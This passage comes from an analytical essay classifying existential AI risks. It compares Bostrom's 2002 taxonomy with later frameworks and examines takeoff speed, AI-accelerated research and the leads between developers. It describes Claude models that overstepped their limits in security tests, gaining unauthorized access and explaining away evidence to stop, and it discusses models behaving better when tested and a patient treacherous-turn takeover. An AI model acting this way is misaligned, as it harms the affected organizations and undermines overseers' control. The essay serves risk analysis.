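The classification also depends on what the creators knew. Critch and Russell call a harm "worse than expected" if the creators foresaw no substantial risk to society, and "willful indifference" if they foresaw one but went ahead without intending harm. In 2002 a team could plausibly have made the mistake Bostrom described without knowing the risk. Developers who publicly warn about the dangers of superintelligence do know it, so the same mistake would now count as willful indifference, which is a harsh label for a team that took serious precautions.

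In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind look instead at what the AI knows. They want to group harms that need similar defences. If an AI running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance, they call this a mistake. They call it misalignment when an AI knows that its developer did not intend the harm and causes it anyway. The solar-system calculator would be misaligned, since a superintelligence would surely know that the person who asked the question wanted to live. Yudkowsky's version, in which the AI fails to look far enough ahead, would be a mistake.

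Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to cause far fewer severe harms than misalignment does, because ordinary testing works well against them. But they use "know" broadly enough to include an AI acting on a bias that training has made instinctive, and even one that sincerely believes a harmful act is good. They also leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work, so their confidence about mistakes does not extend to entry 4.4.

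*The AI risk repository* (2024), which brings together 1,725 risks from 74 documents, gives some idea of how often this problem comes up. Its compilers recorded what caused each risk separately from whether anyone intended it. They attributed 42 per cent of the risks to AI systems and 38 per cent to humans, and classed 35 per cent as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional. They admit that choosing between human and AI is a simplification because many risks come from the two together. Entry 4.4 is one such risk, and two careful people could easily code it differently.

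### A small group in control

In the AI version of entry 6.3, the repressive world regime, a few people control the first superintelligence and choose its goals. If the superintelligence becomes powerful enough to take over, the world may reflect only "the idiosyncratic values of the owners or designers".

This scenario assumes that the people in control have solved the problem that causes the outcomes in entries 4.4 and 6.2, because their machine does what they want. The same narrow world could therefore belong under 6.2 if its makers would be horrified by it, since the machine's goals were faulty, or under 6.3 if they are pleased with it, since the machine worked as intended.

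Bostrom also treats "owners or designers" as one agent, though they may want different things. A company's shareholders might want profit while its engineers want to protect humanity, and an engineer who writes the final goals could ignore the shareholders. Before calling the group a single agent, it helps to ask who could change the machine's goals without the others' consent.

The group might sincerely try to give everyone a good life but impose a narrow idea of what that means. Critch and Russell's scheme would put this under "worse than expected", the same heading they use for a popular product that turns out to harm society. A group that intended harm would come under criminal or state weaponization. Bostrom can put well-meaning and malicious rulers in one entry because he only looks at the world they produce.

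Shah and colleagues' scheme has no obvious place for entry 6.3. They define misuse as a user causing harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment as the AI causing such harm. Neither definition fits a developer taking over the world. Such a takeover is hardly a structural risk either, since they reserve that term for harms that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or one system. They say their four areas are not exhaustive, but this is a serious gap for anyone worried about a developer seizing power.

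Work that makes entries 4.4 and 6.2 less likely can make entry 6.3 more likely. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that a general AI aligned with people's goals would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly add to this risk. They think alignment methods that don't add to it are possible in principle, and they recommend good governance and ways to control AI systems alongside alignment.

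A simple model shows why the tradeoff need not be a reason to give up on alignment. Let *p* be the probability that a superintelligence pursues the goals its controllers chose. Let *a* be the chance of an existential disaster if it does not, and *q* the chance if it does, because the controllers chose badly. The total risk is

(1 − *p*)*a* + *pq*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 90 per cent and *q* is 30 per cent. Raising *p* from 50 to 80 per cent cuts the total risk from 60 to 42 per cent, even though the part that comes from the controllers rises from 15 to 24 percentage points. Better alignment reduces the total whenever *q* is smaller than *a*. But it may also raise *q*, since a machine that reliably obeys is more attractive to people who want to rule the world.

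### Superintelligence as an agent

Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, argues that researchers had studied dangerous technologies in detail but neglected the agents who might use them. Torres defines a tool as any technology an agent could use to achieve its ends, and an agent as any entity, whatever it is made of, that can choose its own actions. Counting weapons is not enough to judge the risk, because a peaceful species with many doomsday weapons might be much safer than a warlike species with only one.

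According to Torres, the literature usually treated superintelligence as a technological risk, although an AI with at least human-level intelligence would be an agent with its own goals. Torres therefore put superintelligence first among five types of agent that might purposely cause an existential catastrophe. Human programmers who deliberately made a superintelligence hostile would also be dangerous agents, even though the machine would kill people, not the programmers themselves.

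The criticism is only partly right about Bostrom's 2002 paper. "Badly programmed" sounds like a product defect, and the entry is listed with nanotechnology and engineered viruses. But the machine in the entry has goals and acts on them, so Bostrom had already described an agent, though he did not discuss what kind.

In Torres's account of human attackers, a person who wants to make humanity extinct must be willing to die too. This rules out most states and political terrorists, who want to survive. A superintelligence or an upload could kill every human and carry on, so the desire to survive would not restrain either of them.

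Torres also assumes that an AI becomes an agent once it is intelligent enough. That needs an argument, since a system might answer very hard questions without choosing any goals. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, suggests in a footnote that the habit of thinking about agents may have come from reinforcement learning and models of an agent in an environment. Discussions of decisive risk, meaning catastrophe through one abrupt event, historically revolved around these. In the simplest such model, one agent chooses actions, and everything else in the world, including all the people, is the environment that responds. Anyone who starts from this model assumes there is only one agent before describing any danger.

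This is a passing remark, not a worked-out history. Bostrom's 2002 entries do not mention reinforcement learning, and he could have got the idea of a lone machine with a supergoal from Yudkowsky's work on goal systems, but the picture is much the same.

### Drexler's alternative

K. Eric Drexler, who worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, made the fullest early challenge to that picture. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed that superintelligence might arrive as a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task. Some services would develop new ones, so AI would improve AI through an increasingly automated research process, and no single machine would need to rewrite itself.

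Drexler's example is translation. A superb translation system might need deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but it would use all of it to turn one text into another and then stop. Drexler uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to support his argument, since it allows even a very intelligent system to have a small goal that it achieves in a minute. Such a system has no reason to acquire resources or protect itself.

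Drexler disagreed with the common assumption among researchers that a collection of very capable agents would act like one big agent. There is no standard way to combine several agents' preferences into one set, and agents can compete or criticise each other's plans. A customer can also ask one agent for advice and then ask its competitor, which would be impossible if they were a single agent.

Drexler also did not think that describing each service as rational would make it dangerous. A standard theorem in decision theory shows that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of something. Drexler points out that an agent that never acts, or acts only once, meets this condition, so rationality in this sense does not imply any ambition to change the world.

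Drexler's future has many agents, their clients set the goals, and no service has goals beyond its task. That future does not require the single machine of entries 4.4 and 6.2, but the dangers in entries 6.3 and 7.1 remain. Drexler recognised both. He expected the hardest questions to be about what humans would choose to do with AI, and he warned that evolutionary pressure could produce dangerous agents that nobody had planned.

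He was right that companies would sell AI as a service and use it to build more AI. He also expected developers to save money by leaving out abilities a task did not require, so that an efficient translation system would never plan a route for a vehicle. But the same general model can now translate a letter, write software and plan a journey. He argued, too, that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value over a set of services. Companies now sell general models as agents that can work through long tasks on their own, so he seems to have underestimated how much customers would pay to hand over a whole job.

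These agents still fit another part of his account, in which agents are one class of product among many. People start them and give them a task. They combine the two pictures, since a single model has broad ability but its goals usually come from its user.

### Agents that went too far in 2026

The three questions can be tried on the real agents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company examined four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In every run, a single copy of a model worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

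People had set the task, and the models kept trying to complete it. Anthropic found that the models were reckless, continuing even when this could do harm, and that they reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that they should stop. It found no goals beyond the task and no attempt to escape oversight.

Recklessness does not fit well into a division between accidents and deliberate acts. A driver who races through a crowded street and hits someone did not want to, but we would not call it a mere accident. A superintelligence could end the world in the same way, by carrying out a plan it knew might kill everybody.

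Anthropic changed how it described the incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures, since the models' output repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated. Later its researchers reran Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, from various points in the record and changed the evidence in front of it. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the model was misaligned, though they sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. If a company with the full record and tools for studying the model's internal activity finds this hard to judge, outsiders will often be unable to tell whether a machine intended what it did.

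People gave these models a task, but training produced a way of pursuing it that nobody had asked for. In a simulated version of one kind of test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, against 31 and 33 per cent for two newer Claude models. The absolute rates are not a guide to normal use, because Anthropic's automated tester was trying to provoke such behaviour and the models that thought they were in a simulation were correct. But the differences between models suggest that much of the recklessness came from training. Anthropic found no single cause, though it thinks that leaving out some alignment training probably contributed. Bostrom's makers "give" the machine its goals, as if somebody wrote them down, which is too simple a description of these models.

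Experts disagree about whether an AI in this position has goals at all. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one expert attributes the harm to human values imprinted on the model. Another argues that a subtask the AI sets itself to serve a human goal is "still an AI goal". Entry 4.4 is consistent with either view, because the solar-system calculator takes its goal from a human and needs to invent only the subtasks.

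The incidents therefore support the middle of Bostrom's story, in which a machine continues an assigned task past the point where its makers would want it to stop, but give little support to the end, in which it overpowers everyone. One of the models stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, although reruns suggest that this was partly luck.

These results offer little reassurance about a superintelligence either. The models did not coordinate with other agents, but each was working alone. They showed no sign of seeking lasting power, but their tasks ended within two days, so they had little use for it. A superintelligence with an open-ended goal would have more reason to seek power and might be better at hiding it. Anthropic itself warns that more capable models may recognise tests and behave better during them.

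### Ten thousand agents and one model

Even the number of agents can be hard to settle. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Roughly 10,000 agents worked on it at the same time over about 88 hours, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has questioned how the company came to its approach, but that dispute is about credit, not how the company organised the agents.

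All the agents ran on one internal model, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Staff divided them into groups whose members could message each other. Some groups tried to prove that the equations never break down, while others tried to prove that they can. When about 100 agents solved a related problem, staff moved agents from other work and gave them the new result. Staff also used an AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. OpenAI's Dan Roberts compared this role to a bumble bee's in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

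The agents were 10,000 running copies of one trained model, so the count depends on whether we count copies or models. Drexler would presumably have counted many agents, because the staff could deal with each group separately and set groups to work on opposite answers. But the agents all served a purpose OpenAI had chosen. In that respect they resembled entry 6.3, in which a few people direct a very capable system, though the aim here was a proof rather than world government.

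Whether the copies share a goal and can work together is more useful for sorting a scenario than how many there are. If thousands of copies of a superintelligence share a faulty goal and cooperate, they belong under 4.4 or 6.2, as one machine would. If their owners set them to compete for customers and resources, entry 7.1 fits better. Even competing copies of one model are likely to share its faults, so a copy that was supposed to catch a rival's reckless choice may make the same choice itself.

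## Checking what the placements assume about speed

The number of agents in a scenario depends partly on timing. If one project is far enough ahead, its machine has no competitors, even if a dozen rival projects would have built theirs a year later.

Bostrom mentions speed all over the 2002 paper, but not always the same speed. In a bang, the disaster that kills everyone is "relatively sudden". In entry 6.1, what happens suddenly is one upload's gain in intelligence. A whimper happens "gradually but irrevocably", and something can become irrevocable long before it has finished happening. It helps to ask about four speeds separately:

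- Growth: how fast a machine, an upload or a whole population of them becomes more capable.
- Seizure: how fast someone turns that capability into control of the world.
- Harm: how long the loss takes once it has begun.
- Lock-in: how soon nobody can prevent the outcome any more, whether or not any harm has begun.

An asteroid kills very quickly, but lock-in comes late. Bostrom thought people who detected an asteroid in time would have a good chance of diverting it with a nuclear bomb. A superintelligence with a hidden fault might kill just as quickly, but lock-in could come years before the first death, when people lost the ability to correct the machine. They might not notice the change.

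| Entry | Growth | Seizure | Harm | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4: superintelligence kills everyone | Not stated | Not stated | Relatively sudden | When people can no longer correct or stop the machine |
| 6.1: transcending upload | Sudden | Fast, through new technologies | No clear end | When the upload can stop others from uploading |
| 6.2: flawed superintelligence | Not stated | Not stated | No clear end | When people can no longer correct or stop the machine |
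| 6.3: regime controlling the first superintelligence | Sudden | Not stated | No clear end | When nobody can overthrow the regime |
| 7.1: evolution | Very fast copying, but no mind has to be superintelligent | Nobody seizes power | Perhaps very long | When nobody can halt the competition |

Bostrom discusses lock-in only for entry 7.1, so the other cells in that column are inferences from his scenarios.

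A bang does not require fast growth. Engineers could spend fifty years developing a superintelligence in public, and it could still kill everyone in a week. Slow progress in AI would make entry 4.4 less likely if people used the time to find the faults, but the entry would still be a bang. The shrieks depend even less on speed, because the definition of a shriek does not mention it. A narrow posthuman regime that took two centuries to gain control would still be a shriek. Sudden growth does matter in 6.1 and 6.3, because it explains how one upload or a small group could get so far ahead of everyone else.

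### Slow whimpers and early lock-in

Bostrom says that the evolutionary whimper may take a relatively long time, but that choices we make in the near term could commit us to it. He suspects that the only feasible way to avoid it may be to keep the process from starting.

Suppose colonists who care only about expansion leave Earth at 90 per cent of the speed of light. Ten years later, a government regrets letting them go and sends ships after them at 95 per cent. If the colonists never stop, the pursuers need 180 years by Earth's clocks to catch them, and the chase ends about 170 light years away. People had less than ten years to prevent the colonists' harm easily, even though that harm might take millions of years.

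The other whimper in Bostrom's list, entry 7.2, is destruction by aliens. He imagines that humanity has become an intergalactic civilization and hostile aliens with significantly better technology begin to conquer it. Or the aliens' physics experiments set off a change in the vacuum of space that destroys everything it reaches. He calls this a whimper because such a large civilization would take a long time to conquer or destroy.

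This scenario counts as a whimper only because of how long the disaster takes, and otherwise fits the definition badly. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization "evolves in a direction" that loses what we value, but here the civilization may be flourishing when an outside agent causes the disaster, perhaps on purpose.

The vacuum disaster also appears among the bangs, in entry 4.8, where a particle accelerator on Earth triggers it. In both entries the destruction spreads at the speed of light, so it would cross the Earth in about 0.04 seconds and a civilization 100,000 light years wide in 100,000 years. The same physical event therefore changes category when the victims are more spread out. By the same reasoning, a faulty superintelligence that killed everybody would be a bang today but a whimper if it first appeared in a civilization that filled the galaxy.

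Bostrom's advice on the two whimpers shows why lock-in is worth recording separately. He wants the danger from evolution to weigh heavily in long-term strategy, but thinks we can safely leave the danger from aliens to future generations, since we can do nothing about it now. Both harms are slow, so speed cannot explain the difference in urgency.

### Where the sudden takeoff came from

The idea that machines would rapidly surpass people was already old when Bostrom used it. The British statistician I. J. Good made the argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result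 an "intelligence explosion".

Good's argument implies that machines would overtake people, but not how quickly. If each machine took ten years to design and build its successor, people would still end up far behind, but they would have decades to react, and other groups would have decades to build their own machines.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and thought an uncontrollable runaway might follow. His main reason was an analogy with evolution. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, which takes many generations. Minds that could do this much faster than we can would bring about a similar jump. The analogy is a reason to expect rapid change, but it does not imply that only one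 machine would have the advantage. Vinge also thought superhuman intelligence might come from large computer networks, or from people working very closely with computers.

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) argued that superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI. AIs would help build better AIs and could copy skills directly from one another. Even if nobody improved the software, he wrote, they would think faster as hardware improved. If hardware speed doubled every eighteen months, that alone would make an AI 16 times faster in six years, which is quick by historical standards but slow enough for competitors to buy the same chips.

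In the 2002 paper, Bostrom treats the suddenness as a condition, not a prediction. He knew that people disputed the idea of a runaway, since he cites both Vinge's essay and a 1998 critical discussion of it by Hanson and others. He does not cite Good.

### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the takeoff at length in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected one AI to go from having little influence to overwhelming power in weeks or hours.

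Yudkowsky's main argument was about feedback. Human researchers have invented writing, science and computers while their brains stayed much the same, but an AI that rewrote its own code would be improving the thing that makes the improvements. He thought this process would probably either stall or accelerate rapidly, because steady growth would require returns to diminish at just the right rate. He also pointed to human evolution, in which fairly small changes to ape brains led to enormously greater abilities.

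Hanson preferred to reason from earlier accelerations. The human economy had grown much faster after people moved from foraging to farming, and faster again after industry began. Another jump of similar size could cut the economy's doubling time from about fifteen years to months or even weeks, so Hanson also expected very fast growth. But the groups that went first in earlier transitions had not taken over the world, because others copied them, traded with them or learned from what leaked out. He thought a capable mind would need a vast number of separate improvements and a great deal of knowledge, and that no single project was likely to produce most of this.

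They therefore disagreed mainly about whether the growth would happen in one place. Fast growth in one project leads to entries 4.4, 6.1 and 6.2, while fast growth shared among many projects leads towards entry 7.1. Accepting everything Good and Vinge wrote about speed doesn't settle whether to expect a shriek or a whimper.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were each only partly right about how AI would develop. Modern systems need huge amounts of data, expensive chips and large teams, and several companies have built similar ones, as Hanson would have expected. But a single general training method has produced ability in law, mathematics and programming at once, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view that the design of the mind would matter more than hand-built knowledge.

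### The 2014 formula

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expressed the dispute as an equation:

dI/dt = O/R

Here *I* is a system's intelligence. *O* is optimization power, the amount of skilled effort that people and machines put into improving the system. *R* is recalcitrance, the amount of that effort each further improvement takes.

If a fixed group of people does all the work and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows by the same amount each year. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself contributes most of the effort, so optimization power rises roughly in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance is still constant, the equation becomes dI/dt = *a*I, where *a* is a constant, and intelligence grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time.

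Growth is faster than exponential if recalcitrance also falls as the system improves. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, then dI/dt = *a*I², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Starting from 1, intelligence after time *t* is 1/(1 − *at*), which becomes infinite when *t* reaches 1/*a*. The equation must stop applying before then, because no real system can become infinitely intelligent.

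Recalcitrance might also rise, because researchers usually find the easy improvements first. The table compares four possibilities. In each, intelligence starts at 1 and initially grows at a percentage rate that would double it in a year if the rate stayed constant.

| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Equation | Years to reach 2 | Years to reach 10 | Years to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
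| Halves | dI/dt = *a*I² | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Stays the same | dI/dt = *a*I | 1 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Rises by 41% | dI/dt = *a*√I | 1.2 | 6.2 | 26 |
| Doubles | dI/dt = *a* | 1.4 | 13 | 143 |

The first doubling takes between about eight and seventeen months in every row, but reaching 100 takes a hundred times longer in the bottom row than in the top one. Early measurements of a takeoff are therefore a poor guide to how it will continue, especially if they are noisy.

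Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff was the least likely. The equation cannot settle how fast a takeoff would be, because intelligence has no agreed unit and recalcitrance (*R*) covers everything that makes progress hard. It is more useful for identifying where people disagree. Most people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is close believe either that AI still contributes little to optimization power (*O*) or that *R* is rising quickly.

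### What a three-month lead is worth

If two projects follow the same exponential path and one is ahead by a time *L*, the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time. For a three-month lead:

- If capability doubles every six months, the factor is 1.4.
- If it doubles every month, the factor is 8.
- If it doubles every week, the factor is about 8,000, because thirteen doublings fit into three months.

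Sudden growth supports the premise in entry 6.1 that one mind leaves all others behind, because it turns even an ordinary head start, of the kind companies have now, into an enormous advantage.

But the factor depends on how many doublings fit into the lead, so slow growth with a long lead can have the same effect. If capability doubles every six months, an eighteen-month lead also makes the leader 8 times as capable. A government that cut off everyone else's supply of advanced chips might gain that advantage without an intelligence explosion.

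If growth is faster than exponential, a fixed lead becomes more valuable over time. Under the equation in the top row of the table, a project three months ahead is twice as capable as its follower when the leader is three months from the point where the equation breaks down. The leader is four times as capable with one month left and 14 times as capable with one week left.

These figures all assume that the follower stays exactly three months behind. But the leader might sabotage the follower, or the follower might steal the leader's model. Theft would nearly eliminate the lead, however fast the growth was. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks theft or leaks are quite likely if companies build very powerful systems and then delay releasing them, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

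Nobody knows what factor of improvement would be enough for a machine to take over the world. A machine that is 8 times better at designing drones still needs a factory to build them. It could take over almost as fast as its abilities grew if it could get what it needed by hacking computers or persuading people, but if it needed new mines and power stations, others would have months or years to respond.

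The value of a lead has become a practical question for governments. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Part of the difficulty is that they measure the lead in months, and three months could be worth very little or almost everything, depending on how fast capability is growing.

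### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The most detailed evidence on growth comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

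These figures allow a rough check on whether Anthropic has reached Bostrom's crossover. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then AI supplies 0.8 of the 2, or 40 per cent of current progress. If the true speed-up is 1.3, the share is only 18 per cent, and if it is 3, the share is 53 per cent. So Anthropic is probably short of the crossover but could already have passed it. The calculation is crude because it leaves out any help from AI before the speed-up and counts human and AI work as separate amounts. METR heard that AI mostly assists researchers and does not yet make the most important contributions on its own.

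Doubling the pace of progress falls far short of the sudden growth in entry 6.1. If capability used to double every six months and now doubles every three, a three-month lead makes the leader 2 times as capable, up from 1.4 times. A ratio of 8, let alone 8,000, would require a much greater acceleration.

The worry is that the acceleration will continue. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, though its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. The post argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human help, less than a year away. But the table above shows that one year of data reveals little about later years.

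Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model also told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They may have overestimated, since the figure comes partly from informal polls. But if they were even half right, most of their extra productivity is not turning into faster progress. Something else must be limiting progress, such as the time and computing power that experiments need, or the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

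There are several reasons to be careful with METR's main estimate. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9 with different choices in the analysis, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Members of METR's team disagreed about some of the analysis, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could give others a roadmap for going faster. His reason fits Hanson's view that useful ideas spread unless somebody works hard to keep them secret.

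A single change in method, the move to models that reason at length before answering, could also explain part of the speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of progress. On three, the best fit was one straight line for older models and another, two to three times steeper, for reasoning models. The fourth showed no acceleration. This pattern suggests a step up to a faster pace rather than one that keeps rising. METR also thinks causes other than AI assistance played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025.

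Even if AI did a large share of a company's research, the company's progress would not necessarily speed up. The AI would add to optimization power, but recalcitrance might rise in proportion and cancel the gain.

Sceptics think that recalcitrance is rising. The Noahpinion blog post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises their arguments. Ramez Naam argued in September that AI could automate only short pieces of research, returns were diminishing, and there was no sign of acceleration yet. METR's findings two months later are good evidence against the last point, at least for Anthropic, but don't refute the other two. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up, but find that each further unit of progress requires more research spending. METR and the economists could both be right for a while, since a company can offset rising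 costs as long as its budget and its AI workforce grow faster than those costs.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a later METR update on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. That matters for lock-in, because people need to notice a dangerous change while they can still do something about it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review sixteen weeks after that date. In sixteen weeks, a model improves by a factor of about 1.5 if capability doubles every six months, and by a factor of about 13 if it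 doubles every month.

### How far apart the developers are

For entry 6.1, the gap between developers matters as much as their speed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the benchmark score of each model that anyone can download and counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla reported that Chinese open-weight models were about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

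The 93 days are close to the three months in the worked example. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about its results, reports that this length doubled about every 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 1.8 in 93 days and 3.2 in 177 days. The comparison mixes two different tests and uses an older trend, but even if growth were now twice as fast, the factors would be about 3 and 10. Those are large commercial advantages, but they do not resemble a world in which everyone else has stayed at a human level.

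The gap in days between the leaders and the followers has not grown much. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release in November 2026. If the leaders now make twice as much progress in a day, a constant gap in days means a growing gap in capability. But the followers must then have sped up too, as Hanson would have predicted.

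Comparisons like these leave out models that companies haven't released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic had unreleased models, and The Indian Express reports that METR learned of three that finished training between July and October. An intelligence explosion would probably begin with unreleased models inside a company, so a public ranking could look close until very late.

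### Forecasts of a sudden takeoff

Forecasters who have followed the same evidence still disagree, though by less than one might expect. Patel (2026) hosted a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo saw a more than 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and he expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil put the chance at around 20 per cent and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that society needs a plan in either case. Even a one-in-five chance within about two years is high for someone deciding whether to prepare.

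Patel has moved towards the faster view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that he would recently have put superintelligence most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He thinks automated research will compress a great deal of progress into one year. His argument rests partly on how quickly AI went from failing at simple arithmetic to solving famous mathematical problems. But a computer can check a proof in minutes, while AI researchers may have to wait weeks for a large training run to show whether an idea works.

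These are mostly forecasts of growth, but Christiano comes closer to forecasting a seizure of power. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports that he gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He also fears that the people responsible for assessing risks would notice the danger too late, so that lock-in would come before any visible harm. If the first such system stayed in one company's hands, the outcome could look like entries 4.4, 6.2 or 6.3. If it leaked, which he thinks could well happen, several groups would have one, and none could count on the lead that those entries depend on.

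## Placing a slow loss of control, and later classifications

If powerful AI leaks and several groups have it, perhaps nobody will be able to take over the world, but people could still lose control of the AI. Only one of Bostrom's 2002 AI entries describes anything like this, because most of them involve either a single agent acting quickly or competition without a leader that unfolds slowly.

| | Something happens suddenly | The loss is gradual |
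|---|---|---|
| One agent takes control | Entry 4.4 (everyone dies); entries 6.1 and 6.3 (a mind becomes superintelligent) | No AI entry |
| Nobody is in control | No AI entry | Entry 7.1 (competition among uploads and machines) |

Entry 6.2, the flawed superintelligence, is hard to place because Bostrom doesn't say how fast it happens. His definitions do not require these combinations. In entry 7.2, hostile aliens slowly conquer a large civilization, so he could imagine an agent causing a gradual loss. But anyone sorting an AI scenario that belongs in one of the two empty cells has no example to compare it with.

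### A patient takeover

A superintelligence with faulty goals might have little reason to hurry. If it could make paperclips for a billion years, waiting fifty years would use up 0.000005 per cent of that time, but it could lose everything in a failed rebellion. It would need to act quickly only if people were about to change its goals or a rival machine might take over first. Until then it could do what its makers wanted, and they might put it in charge of factories, power stations and weapons because it ran them so well.

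Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, divide such a takeover into stages. The AI rebels against its creators at the "treacherous turn". It is then "jailed" until it escapes their control, and "hidden" while it is on the internet but too weak to take over the Earth. They thought these stages might pass in weeks or years, but a patient AI could take decades.

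A long wait, like slow development, does not change the category. The result is still a bang if the machine then kills everyone quickly, and a shriek or a crunch if it holds people back forever.

The sorting questions fail only when the machine causes human extinction slowly. Suppose it provides such agreeable artificial companions that couples have one child on average. Each generation would be half as large as the one before, and 8 billion people would dwindle to one person in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. None of the four definitions covers this slow extinction, though someone who accepts the machine as a form of posthumanity could call it a shriek.

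### A fast collapse with nobody in charge

The opposite case is a disaster that happens quickly although no agent seeks it. Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to explain how this could happen:

1. Something small goes wrong, such as a bug in one AI model.
2. The fault spreads to other systems that rely on the model's output.
3. Those systems act on the bad information and pass on worse, so the error grows.
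4. Past some threshold the whole network changes abruptly, like glass shattering under pressure.

People were able to step in and reverse the damage from the 2010 flash crash, but they might not have that chance if the interacting systems controlled missiles.

Bostrom's definitions work well for classifying the outcome. The collapse is a bang if it kills everyone, a crunch if the survivors never rebuild, and not an existential disaster if they do. The word "accident" in the definition of a bang is broad enough to cover a failure that no single person or machine caused. His list of causes is less helpful, because a reader who files the event next to entry 4.4 will look for a machine with the wrong goal, even though every machine may have been working as intended.

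### How people could lose influence gradually

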